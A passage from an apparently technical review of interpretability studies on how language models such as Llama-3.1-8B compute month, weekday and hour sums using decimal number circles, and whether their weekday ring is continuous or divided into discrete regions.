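| 4 | 65 | 82 | 98 |
| 5 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 7 | −9 | −10 | 84 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The remainder after division by 7, which a weekday calculation needs, could be read with only near-chance accuracy in seven of the eight models tested. The exception is DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest, so today's biggest models may not lack this information. Llama 3 8B is also less limited than it first appears, because the remainders for 3 and 4 are both fairly easy to read from its number vectors, and together they determine the remainder for 12.

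Being able to read a remainder with a probe doesn't mean that the model uses it to add. Feucht and colleagues fitted probes for every period from 1 to 150 to Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of ordinary addition prompts, where the sum appears. They could reliably recover only the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100. The calendar periods 7, 12 and 24 were not among them.

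The difference matters when a sum passes the end of the year. Adding six months to August, the eighth month, gives 14. On a circle with period 12, 14 falls at the same point as 2, which is February, whereas on a circle with period 10 it falls at the same point as 4, which would be April. A model that adds on decimal circles therefore has to compute 14 first and then convert it to 2.

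## How Llama computes month, weekday and hour sums

A model that adds on decimal circles must represent the number 14 (8 + 6) at some point between reading "six months after August" and answering "February". Feucht and colleagues found that number in Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the question, in layer 18 of 32. They also found that the model uses largely the same few neurons for month, weekday, hour and ordinary sums.

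### Mistakes past the end of the cycle

The researchers asked questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and "What day is three days after Friday?", along with similar ones about hours on a 24-hour clock. The amount added went up to two full cycles (24 months, 14 days or 48 hours). For comparison, they also gave the model 10,000 ordinary sums of two numbers from 1 to 100, and it got 97% right.

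When the offset was no longer than one cycle, Llama answered 97% of the hour questions correctly, compared with 82% for months and 92% for weekdays. These figures aren't comparable with those of Engels and colleagues, who used the older Llama 3 8B and a different prompt, and counted only the names of months or days as possible answers. Wording alone can change accuracy a lot. When Feucht and colleagues rephrased the month question to be about someone's birthday, accuracy was 51%, and when they rephrased it to be about a pregnant woman's due date, it was 19%.

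The pattern of errors on a single prompt is more informative. Each sum adds the offset to the number of the starting month, weekday or hour, counting from January = 1, Monday = 1 and midnight = 0. The table shows accuracy by how far this sum runs past the end of the cycle.

| Task | Sum in first cycle | Sum in second cycle | Sum in third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68% | 31% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 88% | 25% |
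| Hours | 100% | 81% | 18% |

If Llama added months by rotating around a ring, four months after November should be as easy as four months after January, because both require the same rotation. Instead, the model treats January as a starting point and does worse once the sum passes December. This is evidence against rotation, but it is not decisive, because larger sums also tend to involve adding more months, and larger offsets are probably rarer in the training text.

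### Two routes to February

If the model adds months by rotation, month k sits at 30k° on a circle of twelve. To add six months to August, the model would start at 240° and rotate by 180° to reach 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°. That is February's angle, so the model would get the answer without computing 8 + 6 = 14.

If the model adds in base 10, it treats August as 8 and places 8 and 6 on several number circles at once. On each circle the two angles add up to the angle for 14.

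| Period | August (8) | Offset (6) | Sum (14) | February (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° | 144° |
| 10 | 288° | 216° | 144° | 72° |
| 20 | 144° | 108° | 252° | 36° |

A later step has to turn 14 into February. Features with periods 2, 5 and 10 have the same values for 14 and 4, so the model also needs a longer period, such as 20, or some other record of the tens digit.

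The second route also adds angles, but on the number circles instead of the calendar ring. The two routes would produce different intermediate results. "One month after January" and "six months after August" are both February, so rotation would put the model in the same state for both. Base-10 addition would first give 2 for January and 14 for August.

### Where the month and the offset meet

To find where the model combines its inputs, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), a form of activation patching in which an optimiser chooses the part of the activation to replace. It takes two prompts, an original and a source, and changes the original's activation to

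h_new = h_original + R · (Rᵀ · h_source − Rᵀ · h_original).

The columns of R are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span a small subspace of the 4,096-dimensional activation space. The new activation has the source's values inside that subspace and keeps the original's everywhere else. The optimiser keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts R until the swap changes the answer as the researchers intend.

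The output they want depends on which variable they are looking for. Suppose the original prompt is "one month after July" and the source prompt is "three months after January".

- Swapping only the input should give one month after January, which is February.
- Swapping only the offset should give three months after July, which is October.
- Swapping the answer should give April, the source's own answer.

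Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer on pairs of prompts not used in the optimisation. The researchers measured it at the last token, before and after the MLP in each layer. The results below are for layer 18, with subspaces of 8 to 16 dimensions.

| Task | Input, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93% | 98% | 85% |
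| Weekdays | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Hours | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Addition | 62% | 64% | 97% |

Just before the layer-18 MLP, the model keeps the input and the offset separate enough to change one without the other. Just after it, interchange accuracy for the input month falls by about 80 points. This suggests that the MLP combines the two. Patching whole activations shows similar timing for weekdays, with the offset reaching the last token around layer 15 and the input day by about layer 18. Ordinary addition fits this pattern less well, because the two numbers are already partly mixed before the MLP.

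A known weakness of DAS is that an optimiser searching thousands of dimensions may find a subspace that produces the right swaps even though the model doesn't normally use it that way. Holding back some pairs for testing protects against this less than it seems to, because the training and test pairs all came from the same 70 weekday questions, out of 98, that Llama answered correctly. The near-perfect weekday scores are therefore better evidence of where the information is than of how the model arranges it.

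Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find the answer's calendar ring at the last token before layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer itself appears. This is what one would expect if the model builds the ring after adding. However, they used circular probes on only the top five principal components, so they could have missed an earlier ring, just as a plain plot had failed to show the one in Mistral.

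### Swapping sums between tasks

The strongest evidence comes from moving activations between month questions and ordinary addition prompts. If the model computes 8 + 6 on the way to February, the result of "6+8=" should work inside a month question, and vice versa. Feucht and colleagues tried both swaps at the last token, replacing the combined answer subspaces that DAS had found separately for the two tasks. DAS was never trained on swaps between tasks, so the subspaces were not optimised to produce this result.

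They first patched states from addition prompts into the calendar tasks. Patching in the state from "6+8=" should change the answer to any month question to February. At layer 18, such patches produced the predicted month about as often as the unmodified model answers comparable month questions correctly. The predicted answer appeared at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours, compared with 8%, 14% and 4% for guessing. The model did not output the patched number itself, except for hours, where the answers are numbers.

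In the reverse experiment, patching from "six months after August" into an arbitrary addition prompt should make the model output 14 if it first adds 6 and 8. Over 60% of such patches gave the predicted sum, and none made the model name a month. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers, which would not happen if the model rotated directly to March.

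The 60% figure counts answers that were exactly 100 too high as correct. For example, the model sometimes gave 114 instead of 14 for "six months after August". Both numbers have the same positions on the number circles. Month sums never come near 100, and the researchers suggest that the model does not represent the hundreds digit for them. This error is fairly good evidence for the decimal circles, because a rotation along the calendar ring gives no reason to expect it.

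When Llama answered a month question incorrectly, patching into addition still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month. For example, "Twenty months after October" has the sum 30, which should be converted to June.

In the hour task, the conversion from sum to answer is visible because both are numbers. Patching activations from middle layers into addition prompts produced the sum before wrapping, while patching from later layers produced the hour after wrapping. For "ten hours after 18:00", these would be 28 and 4.

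The weekday results are less tidy. The patched sums came out 4 higher than expected, as if the model counted Monday as 5. In a separate steering experiment, the researchers got the most consistent results by counting Saturday as 0, and reported having no good explanation for this. The two numberings agree more than they seem to. If Monday is 5, the following Saturday is 10, and the next Sunday to Friday are 11 to 16. The researchers steered weekdays using periods of 2, 5 and 10, and on these periods 10 to 16 have the same positions as 0 to 6. This doesn't explain why Llama would start at 5. Perhaps it is because people rarely number weekdays in text, whereas they often write August as 8.

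### Steering with probes from ordinary addition

The patches move a whole subspace and leave open what is inside it. To test the circles specifically, Feucht and colleagues took the probes they had fitted for periods 2 to 100 on ordinary addition and used them to set the sum in calendar questions. For a target sum n′ and a period T, they moved the activation at layer 18 to the position

(α · r · cos(2πn′/T), α · r · sin(2πn′/T))

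in the plane of that period's probes. Here r is the activation's own distance from the centre of the circle and α is a scaling factor. "Four months after March" has the sum 7 and the answer July. Setting every circle to 6 should change the answer to June.

On average, this worked for months, weekdays and hours. The probes had been fitted only to prompts like "8+5=", so they couldn't have learned a direction that works for months merely because it correlates with month names. But the edit needed α = 10, which put the activation ten times further out on each circle than before. Results also varied a lot between questions. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" and largely failed on "three months after January". The researchers conclude that these circles alone may not fully override what later layers do, which seems right. The experiment shows that the circles influence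 the answer, but such a large edit is poor evidence that they alone determine it.

It is also unclear which circles the model needs for months. The researchers steered months using circles with periods up to 50, but according to the caption of one overlap measurement, only those with periods of 10 or less overlap substantially with the month subspace. However, the patches into addition recovered 14 (or 114), not 4, so some record of the tens digit must be present, on a longer circle or elsewhere.

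### Twenty-eight neurons

The layer-18 MLP has about 14,000 neurons. To find the ones that do the adding, Feucht and colleagues compared each neuron's output direction d with the answer subspace that DAS had found for addition. The score

ω = ‖Rᵀ · d‖ / ‖d‖

is 1 if the neuron writes entirely into that subspace and 0 if it writes entirely outside it. Most neurons scored low. Twenty-eight, or 0.2% of the layer's MLP, scored above 0.4, a threshold the researchers chose by eye. Repeating the procedure for the other tasks gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were already among the 28.

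To see how much the model depends on these 28 neurons, the researchers set the neurons' activations to zero. In a separate test, they kept the 28 and zeroed all the other neurons in the layer's MLP. The calendar rows in the table use offsets of up to one cycle.

| Task | Unmodified | Without the 28 | With only the 28 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
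| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

Removing 28 neurons hurts performance far more than removing the thousands of others in the same MLP. The comparison is convincing and held up on several other wordings of the questions. Without the 28, the model still does much better than guessing, so other parts of the network must contribute. In the addition test with only the 28, performance dropped mostly on sums of two large numbers, and the researchers suspect that their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

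The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron with period 10 responds the same way to sums of 4, 14 and 24, and it writes into the plane of the circle with period 10. The same holds for the other groups, and the groups write in perpendicular directions. For "four hours after 18:00", the neurons within each of the groups with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 write in somewhat different directions, but each group's outputs add up to roughly the correct angle for 22. The groups with periods 50 and 100 are almost inactive for this question.

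Each neuron in Llama's MLP takes two weighted sums of the activation, passes one through a smooth threshold, and multiplies the results. Seventeen of the 28 neurons use the two sums to read the two inputs separately. In one neuron with period 5, for example, one sum responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other responds when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Both respond to "six hours after 15:00", and the answer, 21, also leaves a remainder of 1. The clock algorithm requires multiplying a function of one input by a function of the other, a step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Feucht and colleagues do not show that the neurons compute the exact products of cosines and sines, so it would be premature to say that the neurons run the clock algorithm on each decimal circle.

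Two neurons with period 2 track whether the sum is odd or even. One fires when one number is even and the other is odd, the other fires when both are even, and they have opposite effects on the model's output. Removing both neurons shifts probability from the correct answer to its neighbours. For a sum of 14, January and March would become more likely and February less likely.

Researchers disagree about whether language models add using a single algorithm or a bag of heuristics. Individually, the neurons look like the narrow rules that Nikankin and colleagues described, but together they look more organised than a bag of heuristics, since each group covers one period and serves all four tasks.

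### Training the circles directly

If the decimal circles matter for month sums, making them cleaner should make the model more accurate. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, using all 1,074 month questions with offsets of up to 95 months and sums of up to 96. The unmodified model answered 36.3% of them correctly.

The researchers added a low-rank adapter, a small set of trainable numbers that adjusts an otherwise frozen model, to the MLP in layer 4. They then trained it without ever telling it the correct month. The training target was instead the shape of the activations at layer 18, on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 for the input and for the offset. For each circle, they minimised

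average over v of ‖m(v) − t(v)‖² / r² + 0.3 · (s/s₀ − 1.25)².

Here v is a value of the input or the offset, such as an offset of 11, and m(v) is the average position of all questions with that value. The target t(v) is the point at angle 2πv/T on an ideal circle aligned with the model's existing one, and r is the original size of the circle. The second term keeps the scatter of the individual questions, s, at about 1.25 times its original value, s₀.

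For comparison, they trained another adapter in the ordinary way, on the correct answers. Both used only questions with sums up to 24.

| Model | All sums | Sums 2–24 | Sums 25–48 | Sums 49–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 36.3% | 79.0% | 22.9% | 27.4% |
| Trained on answers | 71.9% | 100% | 78.0% | 58.6% |
| Trained on circles | 73.3% | 96.8% | 66.9% | 67.9% |

Training on the circles alone did about as well as training on the answers, and better on the sums furthest from the training range. These results use the best settings for each method, so both totals are probably a little high. When Todd and colleagues instead chose the settings by accuracy on sums from 25 to 36, the two methods tied at 62.8%.

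The controls suggest that the particular circles matter. Training on random planes lowered accuracy to 28.4%, and training on the right planes with shuffled target positions lowered it to 10.2%, close to guessing. Arranging the values along a straight line helped, but accuracy reached only 60.5%. It is harder to explain why training only the circles with period 2, which separate odd from even, reached about 63%, since parity alone cannot distinguish January from March.

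Ordinary training on the answers supports the same conclusion. At layer 18, it raised the fit of the sum's circles to an ideal circle (R²) by 0.23 on average for the decimal periods from 2 to 50, compared with about 0.04 for other periods. Even when trained only on month questions, the model improved its decimal arithmetic instead of developing a method based on a twelve-month period.

Todd and colleagues then tested whether the cleaner circles explained the trained model's better performance. They took the sharpened positions on the input and offset circles from the trained model and patched them into the original one. The original model's accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%, no more than it did with a random subspace of the same size, which suggests that the cleaner circles were not what made the trained model better.

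The improvement was in other directions of the activations. Patching the 16 directions along which the trained and original models differed most brought accuracy to 68.9%. These directions mainly encoded the sum. Replacing their contents with the average over all questions with the same sum still gave 60.5% accuracy, while averaging over all questions with the same offset gave 22.2%.

Timing probably explains much of this. The patched circles encode the input and the offset, but the MLP has already combined the two by the end of layer 18, so cleaning up the circles there comes too late to improve the sum. Training works because the adapter is in layer 4 and changes all later computation, which then produces a clearer version of the sum outside the supervised planes.

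The 73.3% is therefore good evidence that the decimal circles are connected to the calculation, since pushing them towards the right arrangement repairs it and pushing them towards a wrong one breaks it. It isn't evidence that the tidy circles at layer 18 produce the better answers themselves. The circles seem to influence the calculation without being the only representation it depends on, which also fits the need for a scaling factor of 10 in the steering experiment.

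### What the calendar ring does

The earlier edits to the ring are consistent with this, because they changed only the input to the calculation. In "six months after August", moving August's point to October's would make the later layers add 10 and 6 instead of 8 and 6, so the answer would become April.

The timing also matches, since those edits stopped working around layers 15 to 17, shortly before the layer in which Feucht and colleagues found the sum. The edits averaged out everything except the ring, so the ring alone must be enough for later layers to work out which number to add. Llama thus seems to represent the input on the calendar ring, switch to ordinary numbers, and represent the answer on the ring from about layer 22. Engels and colleagues were right that the model uses the ring, but their further claim that circles are the basic unit of computation in these tasks can hold for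 Llama only if it refers to the decimal circles.

Nobody has shown how the model converts a position on the ring into the number 8, and Feucht and colleagues did not study how it converts 14 into February. The model might subtract 12, or it might have learned separately that 13 means January, 14 means February and so on. Falling accuracy with larger sums would fit a learned list that is less complete for larger numbers, but it doesn't rule out subtraction.

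Todd and colleagues found that training an adapter on the answers helped only when the adapter was in layer 14 or earlier, well before the conversion. This is puzzling if many errors come from the conversion, because training the later layers should then fix them. One possible explanation is that the original model's sum is clear enough to read out as "30" in an addition prompt but not clear enough to convert reliably into June.

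All the questions also require the model to count forwards. Feucht and colleagues did not ask which month is four months before July or how many months lie between July and September, and a model could plausibly handle those questions differently.

### Other models

Feucht and Todd's results all come from Llama-3.1-8B, and the evidence from other models is indirect. Haim and McNamee found a shift from the input tokens to the last token in Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. This fits the timing in Llama, but we would expect the same shift whether the models used rotation or base-10 addition.

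*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that roughly the 50 to 100 most important neurons in each layer overlap most across written sums, computer code and word problems. This supports the idea that models reuse their arithmetic in different settings, but the comparison did not include calendar questions.

The main reason for caution is a result from Gemma4-12B-it, a newer Google model that accepts text and images. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas et al., 2026) used DAS to find a 22-dimensional subspace that controls the model's answers to ordinary addition and subtraction. Intervening on only the 11 directions in it that were most closely aligned with Fourier features recovered 23% of the full subspace's effect, compared with 84% in Llama-3.1-8B. The decimal circles that dominate Llama's arithmetic may be only a small part of Gemma's.

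The two models also write numbers differently, which may account for some of the gap. Gemma produces a number one digit at a time, whereas Llama has a single token for every number up to 999. Just before answering, Gemma has to select the first digit while keeping track of the rest. Juan and colleagues found 13 directions that keep track of the remaining digits. When two numbers shared a first digit, swapping these directions left that digit unchanged and changed the next one to match the other number in 77.6% of cases.

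Patching between month questions and ordinary sums in another model would be a more direct test. Mistral 7B is the obvious candidate because Engels and colleagues found circular representations of both the input and the answer in it. Most of its mistakes are also one step too early, which doesn't look much like Llama's trouble with passing December.

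## Whether the ring is continuous between neighbouring days

Before answering, Llama-3.1-8B converts a day's position on the calendar ring into an ordinary number. This requires only seven positions on the ring. A curve through the seven days also includes the points between them, which may or may not represent anything in the model.

A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday could represent midnight, or uncertainty about which of the two days the text refers to. If it represents neither, the curve between the days exists only because a researcher drew it. Gupta and colleagues call the ring continuous only if ordinary inputs produce activations between the days and moving an activation there affects the output as an intermediate value would.

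### Early and late in the day

Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" for all seven days. They took the activations from layer 30 of 32 and projected them onto the top two principal components of the activations for the days. The "very early" version of each day lay closer to the previous day, and the "very late" version lay closer to the next one. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results. They concluded that the ring respects "a continuous notion of time".

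This evidence is weak because it consists of a plot of a few phrases, without measured angles or a comparison with phrases unrelated to time. The researchers also did not test whether the model uses the shifts.

The size of the shift matters as well as its direction. If position on the ring advanced steadily through the week, each day would cover 51.4° and each hour about 2.1°. With noon at the day's usual position, 1 a.m. would be 23.6° back towards the previous day and 11 p.m. would be 23.6° forward towards the next. A much smaller shift could have a simpler cause. For example, texts about very early Monday probably mention Sunday more often than other texts about Monday do.

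### Steering along a fitted curve

More detailed evidence came in May 2026 from *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, by Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues. They asked Llama-3.1-8B all 49 questions of the form "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32. The model has already computed the answer by that layer, so the ring represents the answer rather than the day in the question. They fitted a curve to the ring in three steps.

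1. Reduce the activations to 64 principal components.
2. Average the activations of all questions with the same answer, which gives one centroid for each day.
3. Fit a periodic cubic spline, a smooth closed curve that passes exactly through all seven centroids.

They then fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. The distance between two outputs p and q is the Hellinger distance,

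d(p, q) = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢ · qᵢ)),

which is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs with nothing in common.

The outputs also formed a ring, because the model gives most of the remaining probability to the right answer's neighbours. If every output gives 90% to the right day and 5% to each neighbour, the outputs for Monday and Tuesday are 0.76 apart, those for Monday and Wednesday 0.97, and those for Monday and Thursday 1. Seven outputs that each favour a single day are enough to produce a ring, so the ring of outputs is not evidence of anything between the days.

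Distances along the two curves matched closely, with a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between the activations matched distances along the output curve less well, at 0.89 for weekdays and 0.53 for months. On a flat, even circle, straight-line distances would correlate with distances along the circle at about 0.98. The low figure for months suggests that their loop bends through several more dimensions.

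The 0.99 is weaker evidence than it seems, because two loops that visit the same seven days in the same order, with fairly even spacing, will always have similar distances between days. The comparison also includes interpolated points from both curves, so the 0.99 partly reflects the similarity of two fitted curves.

Wurgaft and colleagues then intervened on the model by moving the last token's activation from one day's centroid to another's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. They recorded the output at each step and averaged the results over 16 questions. Along the curve, the probability passed through the days in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. On the straight path, it jumped between days that are not neighbours. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, reports in its summary, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control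 Neural Networks*, that the straight path also led the model to predict words that are not days.

The midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is close to the centre of the ring, where the days are hard to tell apart, but on a flat ring it would still lean slightly towards Tuesday and Wednesday. If each day's score were the activation's projection onto that day's direction, Tuesday and Wednesday would each score 0.20 at the midpoint, compared with 0.05 for Monday and Thursday. One would expect a direct jump from Monday to Thursday if each day also had a direction of its own, so the observed jump is some evidence that the days are partly separate features at layer 28.

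### How natural are the outputs?

To compare the two paths, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far each output was from the nearest point q on the output curve, using the Bhattacharyya distance

−log Σ √(pᵢ · qᵢ),

and added this up over the 50 steps. A lower total means that the outputs stayed closer to those the model produces without intervention.

They also worked in the opposite direction, choosing a path along the output curve and using an optimiser to search for activations that would produce those outputs. The search started from a straight line, and the activations it found were closer to the fitted activation curve than that line was. The last two rows of the table give this closeness as R², where 1 is a perfect match.

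| Measure | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Total distance from natural outputs, along the curve | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Total distance from natural outputs, straight path | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Match of optimised path to activation curve | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Match of straight line to activation curve | 0.42 | 0.32 |

Steering along the curve kept the outputs 2.8 times closer to natural ones, averaged over these two tasks and two others, about letters and ages.

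The comparison is slightly uneven because steering in a straight line replaced the whole activation, while steering along the curve changed only the 64 principal components. Some of the straight path's odd outputs may come from losing the information outside those components. The straight path also produces odd outputs only briefly. An output split evenly between Monday and Thursday is roughly 0.35 from the nearest natural one, so fewer than three such outputs out of 50 would account for the entire 0.93.

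The more serious problem for the question of continuity is how the measure defines "natural". The output curve includes the stretches between the days, so an output of 60% Monday and 40% Tuesday counts as fairly natural, even though Goodfire describes the model's outputs as seven clusters. Because the measure assumes that the stretches between clusters are legitimate, a good score cannot show that they are.

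A smooth change in probability is also weak evidence of an intermediate meaning. The model has no word for a day halfway between Monday and Tuesday, so it can only divide the probability between the two names. Near the output, each word's score is roughly a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, so moving the activation gradually from Monday to Tuesday shifts the probability gradually, whether or not the model ever uses the points in between.

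The experiments do show that steering along the curve works better than steering along a straight line. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) build on this in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* by learning a path without labelled centroids. They report that their method produces more natural outputs than competing methods on tasks with few possible answers.

In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of representing a concept, including the closed weekday curve. They picked random points on the curve, many of them between days, and checked whether steering the model towards them produced text about weekdays. Across all the concepts where it applied, the curve method was competitive with the best methods, though no method consistently beat prompting the model. This test does not settle whether the ring is continuous between days either, because a point between Monday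 and Tuesday passes even if the model just writes about Monday.

### Seven steps around the ring

Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve but steered much earlier, at the weekday's own token in layer 2. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." If a is the activation at "Monday", c is Monday's centroid and σ(u) is a point on the curve, the new activation is

x = a + σ(u) − c.

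This moves the day without changing anything else about the sentence. The researchers avoided questions about days in their main test because these push the model to choose one of seven words, which could make its response look discrete. Weekday names take 74% of the next-token probability at the answer position of such a question, compared with 2% at the full stop of the sentences in the main test.

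As the activation moved around the ring at constant speed, the model's output changed in steps, barely changing near each day and then changing rapidly on the way to the next. The activation at the full stop in layer 28 followed the same pattern. The contrast between the days and the gaps grew from layer to layer, so the steps do not arise only when the model chooses a word.

Earlier work gives a reason to read these flat stretches as discrete states. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found that activation space after the first layer divides into regions where small changes hardly affect the output, while crossing a boundary changes it sharply. Networks with random weights have no such regions, and the boundaries sharpen during training. If each weekday has its own region, the curve between two days just crosses a boundary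 between regions.

To map the regions, Gupta and colleagues measured the model's sensitivity throughout the plane around the ring. At each point they computed the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the layer-28 activation changes for a tiny change in each number at layer 2. They then reduced this table to a single number measuring its size. In Llama-3.1-8B, sensitivity had a minimum at each of the seven days. These minima continued inwards and outwards from the ring as spokes, which gave the paper its title, *Spokes, not a Ring*.

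For each direction of the small change, the table shows how many times more sensitive each model was between neighbouring days than at the days themselves.

| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction unrelated to the days | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
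| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The large effect in the first row is another measure of the same staircase. Over all directions, Llama is only 12% more sensitive between the days, and GPT-2 XL shows no real difference. So all three models have the steps, but only two have the spokes, which are fairly faint in Llama.

### Why the layer changes the result

Gupta and colleagues repeated their measurements on the questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used. Steering the weekday token at layer 2 gave a stepwise change, and steering the answer token at layer 28 gave a smooth one. The two groups' measurements are therefore consistent, and their results differ because they steered in different places.

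One ring can give both results. Suppose each day's score is a gain β multiplied by the cosine of the angle to that day, and a softmax turns the scores for Monday and Tuesday into probabilities. A quarter of the way from Monday to Tuesday, the two cosines are 0.97 and 0.78, so Tuesday gets 28% of the probability if β = 5 but less than 0.01% if β = 50. Halfway, the two days are equally likely for either gain. The probability therefore shifts gradually between the days when the gain is low and switches abruptly near the halfway point when it is high.

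Changing an activation at layer 28 leaves only a few layers that could amplify small differences, while a change at layer 2 passes through nearly the whole network.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) suggests why a network would flatten small differences and amplify large ones. If a model stores many features in overlapping directions, they interfere with one another, and later layers need to remove that noise without losing the features. In six models with up to about 9 billion parameters, small changes at an early layer had little effect near the end, as this theory predicts. If this theory is right, later layers would treat a representation of Monday that has shifted slightly towards Tuesday as a noisy Monday and correct it.

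Early steering is the better test of whether the model uses intermediate positions, because later layers can still process them. But the two experiments differ in more than depth, since the early one moves the day in the prompt and the late one moves the answer.

It is hard to separate these factors because no layer allows a clean comparison of the two rings. On the questions, steering the weekday token produced the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and never from layer 22 onward. Steering the answer token had no effect before layer 18, where Llama adds the numbers. The best evidence that depth matters is that the steps sharpened from layer to layer while the steering point stayed fixed.

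### Clock time has its own direction

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the ring encodes time of day, using their "It was {time} on {day}" sentences with 22 clock times. At the weekday token, the first principal component, which tracks the clock time, was nearly perpendicular (88°) to the plane of the ring, and 99.8% of the variation between the average activations for different hours was outside that plane.

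The small remainder that lay in the plane matched what Engels and colleagues had seen. Early times moved each day towards the previous one, and late times moved it towards the next. But the largest shift was 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. On a ring that ran continuously through the week, 6.3° would correspond to about three hours, far less than the difference between noon and 1 a.m. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

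The arrangement resembles seven parallel columns on the corners of a heptagon, with the hour as the height. Monday at 11 p.m. is near the top of one column and Tuesday at 1 a.m. is near the bottom of another, although they are only two hours apart. A ring that represented continuous time would place them close together.

A follow-up test with 84 prompts, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", checked whether the model uses the small shifts. If a point halfway from Wednesday to Thursday meant midnight, moving the activation there should make the model predict a later hour. The move changed the average predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, about a minute. An equally large random change to the activation had a similarly small effect.

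Steering by the same amount along the difference between "late" and "early" activations, with the part along the ring removed, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So Llama represents the time of day at the weekday token and uses it, but not by moving the activation around the ring. This is the most convincing result against continuity because it includes a direction that does change the prediction.

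### Doubt between two days

The other possibility is that points between Monday and Tuesday represent uncertainty about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference between the two days. They recorded the layer 28 activation at the full stop.

Suppose half the sentences about Monday and Wednesday put the activation exactly at Monday and the other half exactly at Wednesday. The average would lie in the direction of Tuesday, although no sentence put the activation there. To avoid being misled by such an average, the researchers also looked at the two groups separately.

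Most activations stayed close to the direction of one of the two days. As the wording became more balanced, they moved towards the centre of the ring. At an even split, they were 21 to 27% closer to the centre than in sentences that gave one definite day. Their angle hardly changed, staying about a fifth of a day from the nearest day's direction, whereas a point halfway between the two days would be half a day away. Five other ways of expressing doubt, including odds and percentages, gave the same pattern.

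For neighbouring days, the two groups were too close together to separate cleanly. The clear results come from pairs two or three days apart, so the evidence is weakest for pairs like Monday and Tuesday. The ring is also hard to examine at the full stop because, in ordinary text, it shrinks to about a tenth of its size at positions after the day's name.

Wurgaft and colleagues had found something similar in a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. They asked about offsets of up to 20 days, which made the model less sure of its answers. When they grouped the questions by offset size, the activations formed several rings of different sizes, stacked roughly like a cylinder. Steering around one of the first three rings changed the day in calendar order, and the outputs were more uncertain on each successive ring. In both studies, uncertainty has a direction separate from the angle that encodes the day.

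### Weekdays in ordinary text

Template sentences could miss whatever the space between days on the ring represents, so Gupta and colleagues also searched ordinary web text. They collected 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens, each ending in the name of a weekday, and recorded the layer 28 activation at that name. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring and the rest to see where the days fell in it.

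The space between neighbouring days looked well filled at first, because activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius and neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. To find out why, the researchers replaced the weekday at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six, then subtracted the average activation of the seven versions from each one. This removes any shift that the preceding text gives to all seven days equally, but not a rotation around the ring, which moves different days in different directions.

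After the subtraction, the scatter fell to 0.23 and the activations formed seven distinct clusters. The preceding text mostly shifts the whole ring without rotating it.

This rules out large rotations better than small ones. A scatter of 0.23 equals about 13° if it all runs around the ring, or six hours on a continuous week. The excerpts are also unlikely to show much about time of day, because Llama processes text from left to right. In "Monday morning", the activation at "Monday" cannot reflect the word "morning".

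The excerpts also exclude words other than the seven day names. One such word, "weekend", lies between Saturday and Sunday on Mistral's ring, so at least one gap can contain a related concept, which a search limited to day names could not find. "Weekend" need not represent a moment between the two days, because a word that often appears near both would land between them for statistical reasons.

The clusters fit the statistical explanation for why the ring exists. The calculation by Karkada and colleagues gives each word a position, and the space between those positions is empty unless other words or contexts fill it.

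### What the discrete reading leaves open

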